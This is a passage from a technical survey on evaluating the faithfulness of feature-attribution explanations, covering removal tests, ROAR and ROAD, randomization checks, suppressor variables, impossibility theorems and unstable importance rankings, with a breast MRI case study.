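If the scores are right, the output drops early and the area is small. Researchers usually average the area over many examples. In the network that returns the larger of two numbers, with input (3, 1) and removed values set to zero, removing x1 first gives outputs of 3, 1 and 0, for an area of 2.5. Removing x2 first gives outputs of 3, 3 and 0, for an area of 4.5.

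Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores. For this input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (3, 0), and the Shapley values are (2.5, 0.5). Both methods rank x1 first, so both get an area of 2.5, and the test cannot show whether x2 should have a nonzero score.

Two widely used tests are deletion, which is essentially pixel-flipping, and insertion. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the pixels from the highest-scoring down, so the output should rise early and the area should be large. In the example, inserting x1 first gives an area of 4.5 and inserting x2 first gives 2.5. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. The combined score is convenient for ranking methods but doesn't show which test a method did badly on.

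An area means little by itself. At (3, 3), deletion gives 4.5 whichever input is deleted first, because each input can replace the other. An area of 4.5 would be poor at (3, 1), but no explanation could do better at (3, 3). The areas are useful for comparing explanations of the same decisions by the same model, and the comparison should include a random ordering.

### When the removal does the damage

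Covering parts of a photograph with black squares produces an image unlike those the model was trained on, so the model's output may change regardless of what the squares cover. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in photographs with the average color, an image network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to recognize the objects therefore remained, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

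In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out patches of an image shifted the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle". A photograph with black squares looks a bit like a crossword puzzle, so the network was apparently classifying the mask.

This can make the removal test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the regions scored highest by each of four LIME explanations and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its prediction. One explanation was for ResNet-50 itself, one was for a copy trained from a different random start, one was for a network of a different type, and one was random. The predictions changed at roughly the same rate for all four. A researcher who had tested only the first explanation would have seen the predictions change quickly and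 might have concluded that the explanation was faithful.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute relevance scores for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average color, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. They repeat this for several fractions of removed pixels, training five networks for each.

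The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 input variables, only four of them informative, and a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the variables had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

On three large collections of photographs, the well-known methods of gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation consistently did worse than a random choice of pixels and no better than a simple edge filter. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

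ROAR tests a retrained network, so these results don't show that integrated gradients misdescribes the original one. If a model uses x1 and ignores its exact copy x2, a faithful explanation gives all the credit to x1. But when we remove x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2 instead, and accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. The problem is common because neighboring pixels in a photograph are often nearly copies of each other.

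The score also depends on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds, neither based on a model. Retrained networks still reached an accuracy of 62 percent when 90 percent of the pixels were removed at scattered positions, but only 5.3 percent when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. They then blurred the heatmaps from a range of explanation methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

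Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' large advantage may therefore come from the compact shape of the regions they remove.

Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that is correct. Suppose the correct label always equals the first of two random bits, and an explanation correctly identifies the bit a model uses. If the model uses the second bit, removing that bit leaves the label readable from the first. A fixed heatmap that always highlights the first bit doesn't depend on the model, but it scores better because removing the first bit makes the label unpredictable. ROAR measures how much the removed inputs reveal about the label, which can differ from how much the model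 relied on them.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining, which is that the gaps left by removed pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose a model has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and removing it leaves a gap on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score. To test whether this happens with real images, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show only where pixels were removed. With masks from one explanation method, the network recognized almost 80 percent of the objects, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

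Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, weighting the four direct neighbors 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbors are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together as a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regular pattern left by the averaging.

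To check whether this helps, they ranked eight explanation methods twice, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. With a fixed filling color, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the best of four related methods in one order and the worst in the other. With the interpolated filling, the correlation rose to about 0.6. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

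ROAD does not remove the advantage of blurred heatmaps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. When two methods produce heatmaps of very different smoothness, it makes sense to blur both to a similar degree before comparing them.

A transformer doesn't need the removed parts of an image to be filled in. It processes the image as a set of patches, so one can leave patches out of the set or block the others from attending to them, which is called attention masking. Jain and colleagues repeated their LIME experiment on a vision transformer, dropping patches instead of filling them in. This time, choosing patches by the model's own explanation changed the predictions fastest, and using the explanation for a copy with a different random start came second. Using the random explanation or the one for ResNet-50 had little effect.

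### The breast MRI study

In a September 2026 study, Poolpol and colleagues applied these ideas to a medical model. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from the ODELIA challenge, each labeled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They divided the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The model, a Medical Slice Transformer, processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. Its accuracy over the three classes was 0.57. It was best at recognizing malignant cases, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

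The researchers compared seven explanation methods: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, two that use only attention weights (last-layer attention and attention rollout) and three that combine attention weights with gradients (Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR). They removed patches in steps of 5 percent and measured the area under the model's confidence curve.

They removed patches in four ways. Black and white masking used values far outside the range of real scans. The third strategy used the lowest intensity found in the scan itself, and the fourth was attention masking. The results for the five methods that explain a particular class were as follows, with lower values being better:

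| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355, and their 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the same method scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. The explanations and the model were identical in both tests. The best method's score hardly changed, but the random order got much worse, probably because black patches had disturbed the model wherever they were placed. A study that used only black masking would have found all the methods practically worthless.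 (The paper gives two different figures for GMAR with attention masking, so that method's exact position is uncertain.)

Which method ranked first also depended on details of the test. In the deletion test with attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied, but Grad-CAM was slightly better for insertion, at 0.637 against 0.621. When the researchers counted only the first 30 percent of removed patches, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead. These differences are too small to justify choosing one over the other.

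HiResCAM did clearly worse than Grad-CAM, although its designers intended it to be more faithful. Their proof was for convolutional networks, and this model is a transformer. A method with a guarantee for one architecture apparently still needs to be tested on others.

Last-layer attention and attention rollout scored 0.407 and 0.413 with attention masking. They produce the same heatmap for every class, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that tracks the model's confidence in one class. For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged the other methods' heatmaps over the three classes. Grad-CAM then fell to 0.475 and gradient attention rollout to 0.409. Much of their lead therefore came from using class-specific heatmaps.

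In the malignant example the researchers show, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, though their test scores differed considerably. A radiologist judging by that picture would have had little reason to prefer one method to another. The study covers one task and one fairly inaccurate model, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other tasks or models. The effect of the masking strategy agrees with what Jain and colleagues found in ordinary photographs, so it is probably more general.

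### Randomizing the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed changing the model instead of the input. In their parameter test, they replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until all the weights are random, and compare the heatmaps before and after. In a second version, they randomize a single layer at a time and leave the others trained. In their data test, they shuffle the training labels, train a network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses for a set of CT scans are shuffled, it cannot show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

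Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps remained almost unchanged in the parameter test even when every layer had random parameters.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in their heatmaps after much of the network had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input image. But the signs of the scores changed, so the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the signs. It stayed high when they used absolute values. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the heatmap shows signed scores or absolute values.

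Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that the amount of change is a poor measure of quality. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which ranks poorly on the randomization test. They covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with patches from a blurred copy and found that LRP and guided backpropagation identified influential regions substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation ranks below all three on the randomization test.

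They give two main reasons for the discrepancy, the first of which is noise. The usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps depends on the covariance of their pixels, which is about zero for two sets of independent random numbers. A method that ignored the model and returned pure noise would therefore get one of the best possible results. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, which helps them in this test.

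The second reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful explanation should give the lake a low score both before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap also hardly changed, which is correct for a model that had hardly changed.

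Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation has to respond to the model's weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and the main finding about guided backpropagation still holds, since intact lower layers cannot explain why its heatmaps persist when all the layers are random.

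The edge filter's good result in the blurring test makes sense, because a heatmap of edges will often cover the object, which is often what the network uses. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments too, the edge filter did as well as methods that use the network's weights. An edge filter is therefore a useful control alongside a random order. If an explanation method cannot beat it, the method's success in a removal test may be due to the photograph rather than to any information about the model.

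### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a case where they know what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers:

1. Insert a shortcut into the training data, such as a particular word that always appears with one class.
2. Train the model.
3. Verify that the model uses the shortcut, for example by adding the word to other texts and checking whether the predictions change.
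4. Compute the relevance scores and see whether the word ranks near the top.

Step 3 is essential because a model can ignore a planted word if the rest of the text is informative enough, and then a low score for the word is correct. Human annotations cannot replace this procedure, because they show what a person would use.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) applied a similar idea to images. It combined two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good heatmap should highlight the digit for the first model and the shape for the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both succeeded, and their heatmaps were visibly different from those for a random network. The result of a randomization test therefore depends on the task. When a picture contains a single object, researchers cannot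 distinguish a method that outlines whatever is there from one that has found what the model uses.

Tests with planted answers are limited because they are run on an altered model. A method that finds a single conspicuous word may still miss faint noise spread over a whole scan, so the planted cue should resemble the one the user is worried about.

### Three criteria, three winners

Even with a perfect way of removing inputs, we still have to decide what a faithful explanation should get right. Three common criteria differ on this. Let φ be the list of scores and R the set of the k highest-scoring inputs.

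**Infidelity** measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input:

INFD = E[ ( Σ_i φ_i I_i − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

Here I is a random change that we subtract from the input. The sum is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the square bracket is the actual drop. Lower values are better.

**Sufficiency** is the drop in output when we keep only the highest-scoring inputs, R: SUFF = f(x) − f(only R). Lower is better, because a small drop means these inputs are nearly enough to produce the output.

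**Comprehensiveness** is the drop in the model's output when we remove the inputs in R and keep the rest: COMP = f(x) − f(x without R). Higher is better, because a large drop means the output depended on the removed inputs.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a small example in which the criteria contradict each other. A model has four inputs, each either present or absent, and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing input 1 alone lowers the output by 12, input 2 by 3, input 3 by 2, and input 4 by 1. When only two inputs are present, the relevant outputs are 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 5 for inputs 1 and 4, 7 for inputs 2 and 3, and 6 for inputs 3 and 4. Infidelity is calculated by removing one input at a time, and R contains the top two inputs.

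| Explanation | Scores | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion has a different winner. A is perfect by infidelity because its scores equal the four single drops, but it is the worst of the three by both other criteria. B is best when the top two inputs are kept, with an output of 7 compared with 6 for C. Removing the top two inputs favors C, because the output falls to 1, compared with 5 for B.

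The contradictions arise because the inputs interact. Removing input 3 alone lowers the model's output by 2 and removing input 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Explanation A predicts a drop of 3 for that pair. Its infidelity is zero only because the test never removed two inputs together, so anyone who reports infidelity has to say which changes they tried.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an underspecified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of scores can be read as predicting the effects of changes, as naming the inputs that the output depends on, or as naming inputs that are enough to produce it. Each reading needs a different test. The choice among them should depend on how people will use the explanation, and the researchers work through the example of the notices that American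 lenders must send when they deny credit.

This explains the four-input example well, but not every disagreement between tests. Rong and colleagues raised the agreement between two removal orders from about 0 to 0.6 by filling the gaps differently, so much of the earlier disagreement was an artifact. Language models have a similar problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that tests like sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be unfair when explanation methods lead to the removal of different amounts of information, and proposes a correction for the expected loss. Only the disagreement that remains after eliminating such artifacts should be treated as a matter of definition.

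### A testing sequence

Someone who has to judge an explanation method for a particular model can combine these tests, starting with those that can rule a method out:

1. **Randomize all the weights and compare the signed scores.** If they stay much the same, the method does not depend on what the model learned, and it should be dropped. A pass means little, since random noise would pass too.
2. **Plant a shortcut in a copy of the model and confirm that the copy uses it.** If the shortcut does not rank near the top, the method misses a dependence that is known to exist. The baseline or propagation rule may be at fault, so it is reasonable to change these settings and try once more.
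3. **Remove inputs in random order from the original model.** If the output collapses almost at once, the removal is producing off-distribution inputs. Use attention masking for a transformer or interpolated filling for another image model before testing any explanation.
4. **Run deletion and insertion, with a random order and an edge filter as controls.** If the scores do no better than the controls in either test, there is no evidence that they reflect this model. If they fail only in deletion, the model probably has other inputs to fall back on, and the explanation has missed them. If they fail only in insertion, the top inputs are not enough without others that received low scores.
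5. **Apply the criterion that matches the intended use.** Infidelity is appropriate if people will rely on the sizes of the scores, comprehensiveness if they want to know what the decision depended on, and sufficiency if they want to know what was enough to produce it. A method that fails here may still be suitable for another use.
6. **Compare the heatmap with what an expert would expect.** By this stage a mismatch probably points to a fault in the model. If the scores have passed the earlier tests and lie outside the tumor, the next thing to examine is what the model found there.

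## What importance scores cannot show

A relevance score describes how one model's output depends on one of its inputs. Many readers of a heatmap or ranking want to know something else, such as whether a variable is related to a disease or what would happen to a patient if the variable's value changed. Scores that pass every faithfulness test can still mislead them on such questions.

### Inputs that matter to the model but not to the target

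Suppose one sensor records a signal z mixed with a disturbance d, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

x1 = z + d,  x2 = d

Suppose a model has inputs x1 = z + d and x2 = d, where z is the target and d is a disturbance independent of z. The best model is f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2, which recovers z exactly. At z = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. Gradient times input gives scores of +3 and −2. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores with a baseline of zero. x2 receives a score of −2 even though it contains no information about z on its own, because the model uses it to subtract the disturbance from x1.

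An input like x2, which improves the prediction although it has no statistical association with the target, is called a suppressor variable. Stefan Haufe and others analyzed the problem in 2014 for models of brain activity. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age. Suppose a typical reading is 120 at age 40 and 135 at age 70. A reading of 140 is 20 above normal for the younger patient but only 5 above for the older one, so the model gives the older patient a lower risk. Age gets a negative score, which a doctor could easily take to mean that old age protects against the disease.

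A suppressor can get more weight than the informative input. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, both inputs contain correlated noise, but only x1 contains the signal. The best linear model's weight on x2 is −c · s1/s2 times its weight on x1, where c is the correlation between the noise in x1 and the noise in x2, and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of that noise. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in x1 has twice the standard deviation of the noise in x2, then x2 gets 1.6 times the weight of x1, with the opposite sign.

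The scores are still correct about the model. If the second sensor in the first example fails and reports 0, the output jumps from 1 to 3, and an engineer would want to know that. Removal tests measure the same dependence, so a method that gives x2 a high score does well on them. But importance to the model is different from association with the target, and a researcher looking for the causes or signs of a disease needs to know about the association. The difference also matters when checking a hiring model for discrimination. A high score for sex may mean that the model uses sex to predict performance, or that it uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another variable.

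Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement that a method mark a variable as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and list gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values among the methods that violate it. Conditional Shapley values, which fill in absent inputs with values that fit the present ones, reduce the problem but don't remove it. If z and d are both standard normal, the conditional scores in the example are 1.25 and −0.25.

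Requiring a method to give zero importance to any variable that is not associated with the target on its own is too strict as a general rule, because some variables are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is positive exactly when two independent variables, each equally likely to be positive or negative, have the same sign. Neither variable alone is associated with the target, so a method that met the requirement would give both zero importance, even though together they determine the target.

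### Correcting for suppressors

For a linear model, one remedy is to replace each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the sensor example, the output equals z. The covariance of x1 with z is the variance of z, and the covariance of x2 with z is zero, so the explanation no longer includes the suppressor.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this idea to single decisions by nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

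1. Approximate the model near the explained input by a linear formula, using LIME, Kernel SHAP or a gradient. Call the formula's output ỹ.
2. Weight the training examples by how close they are to the explained input.
3. Compute each input variable's score as a_i = Cov(x_i, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where the covariance and variance use those weights and λ keeps the result stable when there are few examples nearby.

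The covariance is with the formula's output instead of the true labels, because the labels would explain the task and not the model.

The researchers tested PatternLocal on artificial 64 × 64 images of simple block shapes on a noisy background, where they knew which pixels were informative. In half of the scenarios the noise was smooth, so a network could use background pixels to estimate the noise covering a shape and subtract it. When the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated, PatternLocal generally came much closer to the correct pixels than the other explanation methods. But with moving shapes and smooth noise, two edge filters that don't use the model did as well as PatternLocal or better. The shapes' sharp outlines helped the filters, which failed on brain scans with artificial lesions. On those scans, the regions PatternLocal highlighted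 matched the lesions better than LIME's did.

These results are probably better than someone explaining a real model would get, because the researchers tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, which that person would not have. The method also needs representative training data. It assumes that the same position means roughly the same thing in every example, which is reasonable for standardized medical scans but not for holiday photographs.

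PatternLocal's scores also depend on the size of the neighborhood. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate a score of exactly zero for a suppressor in a small example, but they assume that weighting the data points leaves the covariances unchanged. In the sensor example, with standard normal z and d, equal weights give x1 a score of 1 and the suppressor a score of 0. Weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the explained input give scores of 2/3 and −1/3. In a very small neighborhood, the two inputs are almost uncorrelated, and the suppressor's score is as large in magnitude as that of x1. Users should therefore try several neighborhood sizes. They should also keep the original scores, because PatternLocal is designed to hide the model's dependence on the second sensor, which an engineer would want to see.

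### A score is not a causal effect

Changing a variable may not change the target, even if the two are strongly associated. If a disease causes a fever, temperature is a good predictor of the disease and should get a high importance score. Medicine that lowers the temperature will lower the predicted risk, but the patient will still have the disease.

The sensor example shows the difference between changing an input in the data and changing something in the world. If we overwrite x2 with 0 in the data, the output rises from 1 to 3, although z is still 1. If we remove the disturbance in the world, both inputs change, to (1, 0), and the output stays at 1. A relevance score concerns changes to the data. When something changes in the world, several inputs usually change together. For example, a patient who starts to exercise may end up with a different weight, pulse and blood pressure.

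This is a particular problem for advice based on a model. A bank's model may predict a lower risk of default for applicants with higher salaries, but whether a raise would make an applicant less likely to default depends on why salary and repayment go together in the data. Haufe and colleagues consider it irresponsible to recommend changes as a way to improve the real outcome when they are only known to change the model's output. They cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that, in general, reliable advice of this kind requires complete knowledge of the causal relations among the variables, which observational data cannot provide. Partial knowledge can be enough for weaker guarantees.

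Sarpong and Commey likewise warn that relevance scores have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which are true even less often. A high score can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it still requires a controlled experiment.

### What one number per variable leaves out

Some questions about the model itself are also beyond a list of scores. Take three models with two inputs that are each either 0 or 1. The first outputs 1 only if x1 AND x2 are both 1, the second outputs their average, and the third outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are the same for all three:

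| Model | Output with both inputs | Output with only one | Output with neither | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | +1 |
| Average of x1 and x2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| x1 OR x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | −1 |

If the inputs are two symptoms and the output is a diagnosis, treating one symptom would reverse the first model's decision but leave the third model's unchanged. The scores cannot distinguish these cases, but the two models have different values in the last column, which is the output with both inputs, minus the outputs with each input alone, plus the output with neither.

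Choosing different scores would not solve the problem. The AND model is the same as the product x1 · x2, whose occlusion scores add up to twice the output. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so scores that predicted all three effects would each have to be 1 and yet add up to 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single variables fail in this way on extremely simple functions, even if there is only one group of correlated variables. It scores groups of variables instead, which removes the contradiction. However, a group containing both x1 and x2 would get a score of 1 in all three models, so the score does not show how the group's members work together.

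Interaction values, which TreeSHAP can compute for decision trees, are more informative here. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) uses them to supplement ordinary SHAP scores for this reason. But a model with 20 input variables has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to read for every decision. It seems practical to compute the pairwise values and report only the few largest.

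Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao also shows that a local explanation can be far simpler than a global one and still be accurate in the region it covers, so the theorem is mainly a reason to state which region an explanation is meant for.

### When a score cannot predict the effect of a change

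A variable can have a positive Shapley value or integrated gradients score even when increasing it would lower the output, though people often read a positive score as a sign that the output would rise. Suppose two models have one input x, and both output 0 at the baseline x = 0. The first outputs x. The second model's output rises twice as fast until x = 1.5, where it reaches 3, and then falls equally fast. At x = 2 both models output 2, so by completeness x has a score of 2 in both. But if x increases to 2.1, the first model's output rises to 2.1 and the second's falls to 1.8.

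Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. They consider someone who uses relevance scores to decide between two possible behaviors of the model near an input, such as "increasing this variable raises the output" and "increasing it does not". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the first behavior when it is present, and specificity is the probability of rejecting it when it is absent, each in the worst case over the models considered. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and to classes of models that are moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. For every way of using the scores,

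specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In the worst case, importance scores are no better than guessing without them. Always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both.

The result covers three practical questions: how the output responds to small changes in an input, whether the model depends on a spurious variable, and which change would reverse a decision (known as recourse). On the second question, a variable can score zero even though the model depends on it strongly. This happens to a variable x if the model's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 by the time x reaches the patient's value.

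Later papers have described the theorem inaccurately. *The Attribution Impossibility*, for example, reports that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also doesn't rule out all relevance scores. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly describes the effect of small changes. In the example, it is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second. The theorem shows that a user cannot tell from the scores alone whether SHAP fails for a particular trained model, not that it fails for every one.

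The remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. To find out whether changing x by at most 1 could raise the output above 2.5, a user can run both models at a range of values between 1 and 3. The first model reaches an output of 3 at x = 3 and the second at x = 1.5, so x should go up for the first model and down for the second. Searching this way takes a lot of computation when several variables may change at once, but a user with a specific question usually needs only a small part of the search.

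### Small changes that alter the heatmap

Gradient scores can change abruptly while the output hardly changes, as in the two-number network when x2 becomes larger than x1. This also happens in smooth functions such as f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x), which never differs from x by more than 0.01. Its gradient is 1 + cos(100x), so moving x from 0 to 0.0314 changes the output by only about 0.03 but reduces the gradient from 2 to about 0.

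Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe two earlier findings about image networks. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) found that small alterations to an image could change the heatmap without changing the network's classification. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) found that alterations too small to see could turn the heatmap into an unrelated picture while the scores for all the classes stayed about the same. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so a heatmap from someone with an interest in the result deserves an independent check.

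Even accidental changes to an image can substantially alter its heatmap. Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to 10,000 small photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the range of pixel values. The network's accuracy fell only mildly, but the heatmaps became much less similar to the originals. A medical scanner could easily produce noise of this size.

The cause is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If the curvature (measured by the norm of the matrix of second derivatives) is at most H along a path of length L, the gradient can change by at most H · L between its ends. In the sine example, the curvature is as high as 100, so a path of 0.0314 allows a change of up to 3.14, and the actual change is 2. Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the curvature during training in three ways:

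- **Weight decay** penalizes large weights, which limit how sharply the network can bend.
- **Softplus activations** replace the ReLU's kink with a smooth curve, σ(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)). The second derivative is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a smoother network.
- **A curvature penalty** adds the squared norm of the second derivatives to the training objective. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so the researchers estimate it using random directions.

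Each of the three methods made the heatmaps more stable, and combining them worked best. But all three require retraining the model, which someone explaining a finished model usually cannot do. The options that don't require retraining are weaker. Averaging over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad, makes such changes harder but not impossible. One can also use softplus only while computing the explanation, but the explanation is then of a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

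Stable scores are not always desirable. For f(x) = |x|, the quickest way to increase the output is to raise x if it is 0.01 and to lower it if it is −0.01, so correct advice has to change abruptly at zero. A user can test how much this matters by repeatedly adding realistic measurement noise to the input and recomputing the scores. If the leading variables change while the output does not, the ranking is too fragile to present as the reason for the decision.

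### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Researchers often decide which variables are the main predictors of an outcome by averaging the size of each variable's relevance scores over a data set. However, training on the same data with a different random seed could have produced a slightly different model. When two variables carry nearly the same information, one model may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second.

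In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then have all three of the following properties:

- **Faithful:** if a variable has a higher score than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one variable above the other in every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of scores that add up to the output.)

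To prove this, suppose one trained model gives variable j a higher score than k, and another gives k a higher score than j. A complete ranking must place one variable above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, this order also applies to the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put k above j, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to the first model if the ranking puts k above j.

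The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a computer program that verifies each logical step. The theorem assumes only that two models with opposite orders exist, so its practical importance depends on how common such models are. The researchers trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public data sets. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about the order. By this standard, 52 of the data sets, or 68 percent, were unstable.

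That standard is easy to meet when there are many pairs. Among data sets with at least 20 variables, 40 of 43 were unstable, compared with 12 of 34 among the smaller ones. The survey therefore shows that some part of the ranking is usually unreliable, not that the whole ranking is. Correlation alone does not cause instability. In a data set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs changed order, because one variable in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

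Instability can also affect individual decisions. In a simulation with five correlated income variables, the researchers trained 25 models and compared the main reasons for their loan rejections. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which model was used.

Their remedy, called DASH, is to train several models, average each variable's importance over them, and report a tie when the difference between two variables is small compared with its variation. On artificial data, using 25 models reduced the share of reversed pairs from between 16 and 19 percent to between 3 and 4 percent. Resampling the data used to explain a single model did not help, because the instability came from training. To keep the chance of a wrong order at about 5 percent, the number of models should be at least

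M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two variables and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For two nearly identical tumor measurements with Δ/σ = 0.15, this comes to about 120 models. In practice, the order became stable at 50, but at 25 it still reversed 29.8 percent of the time.

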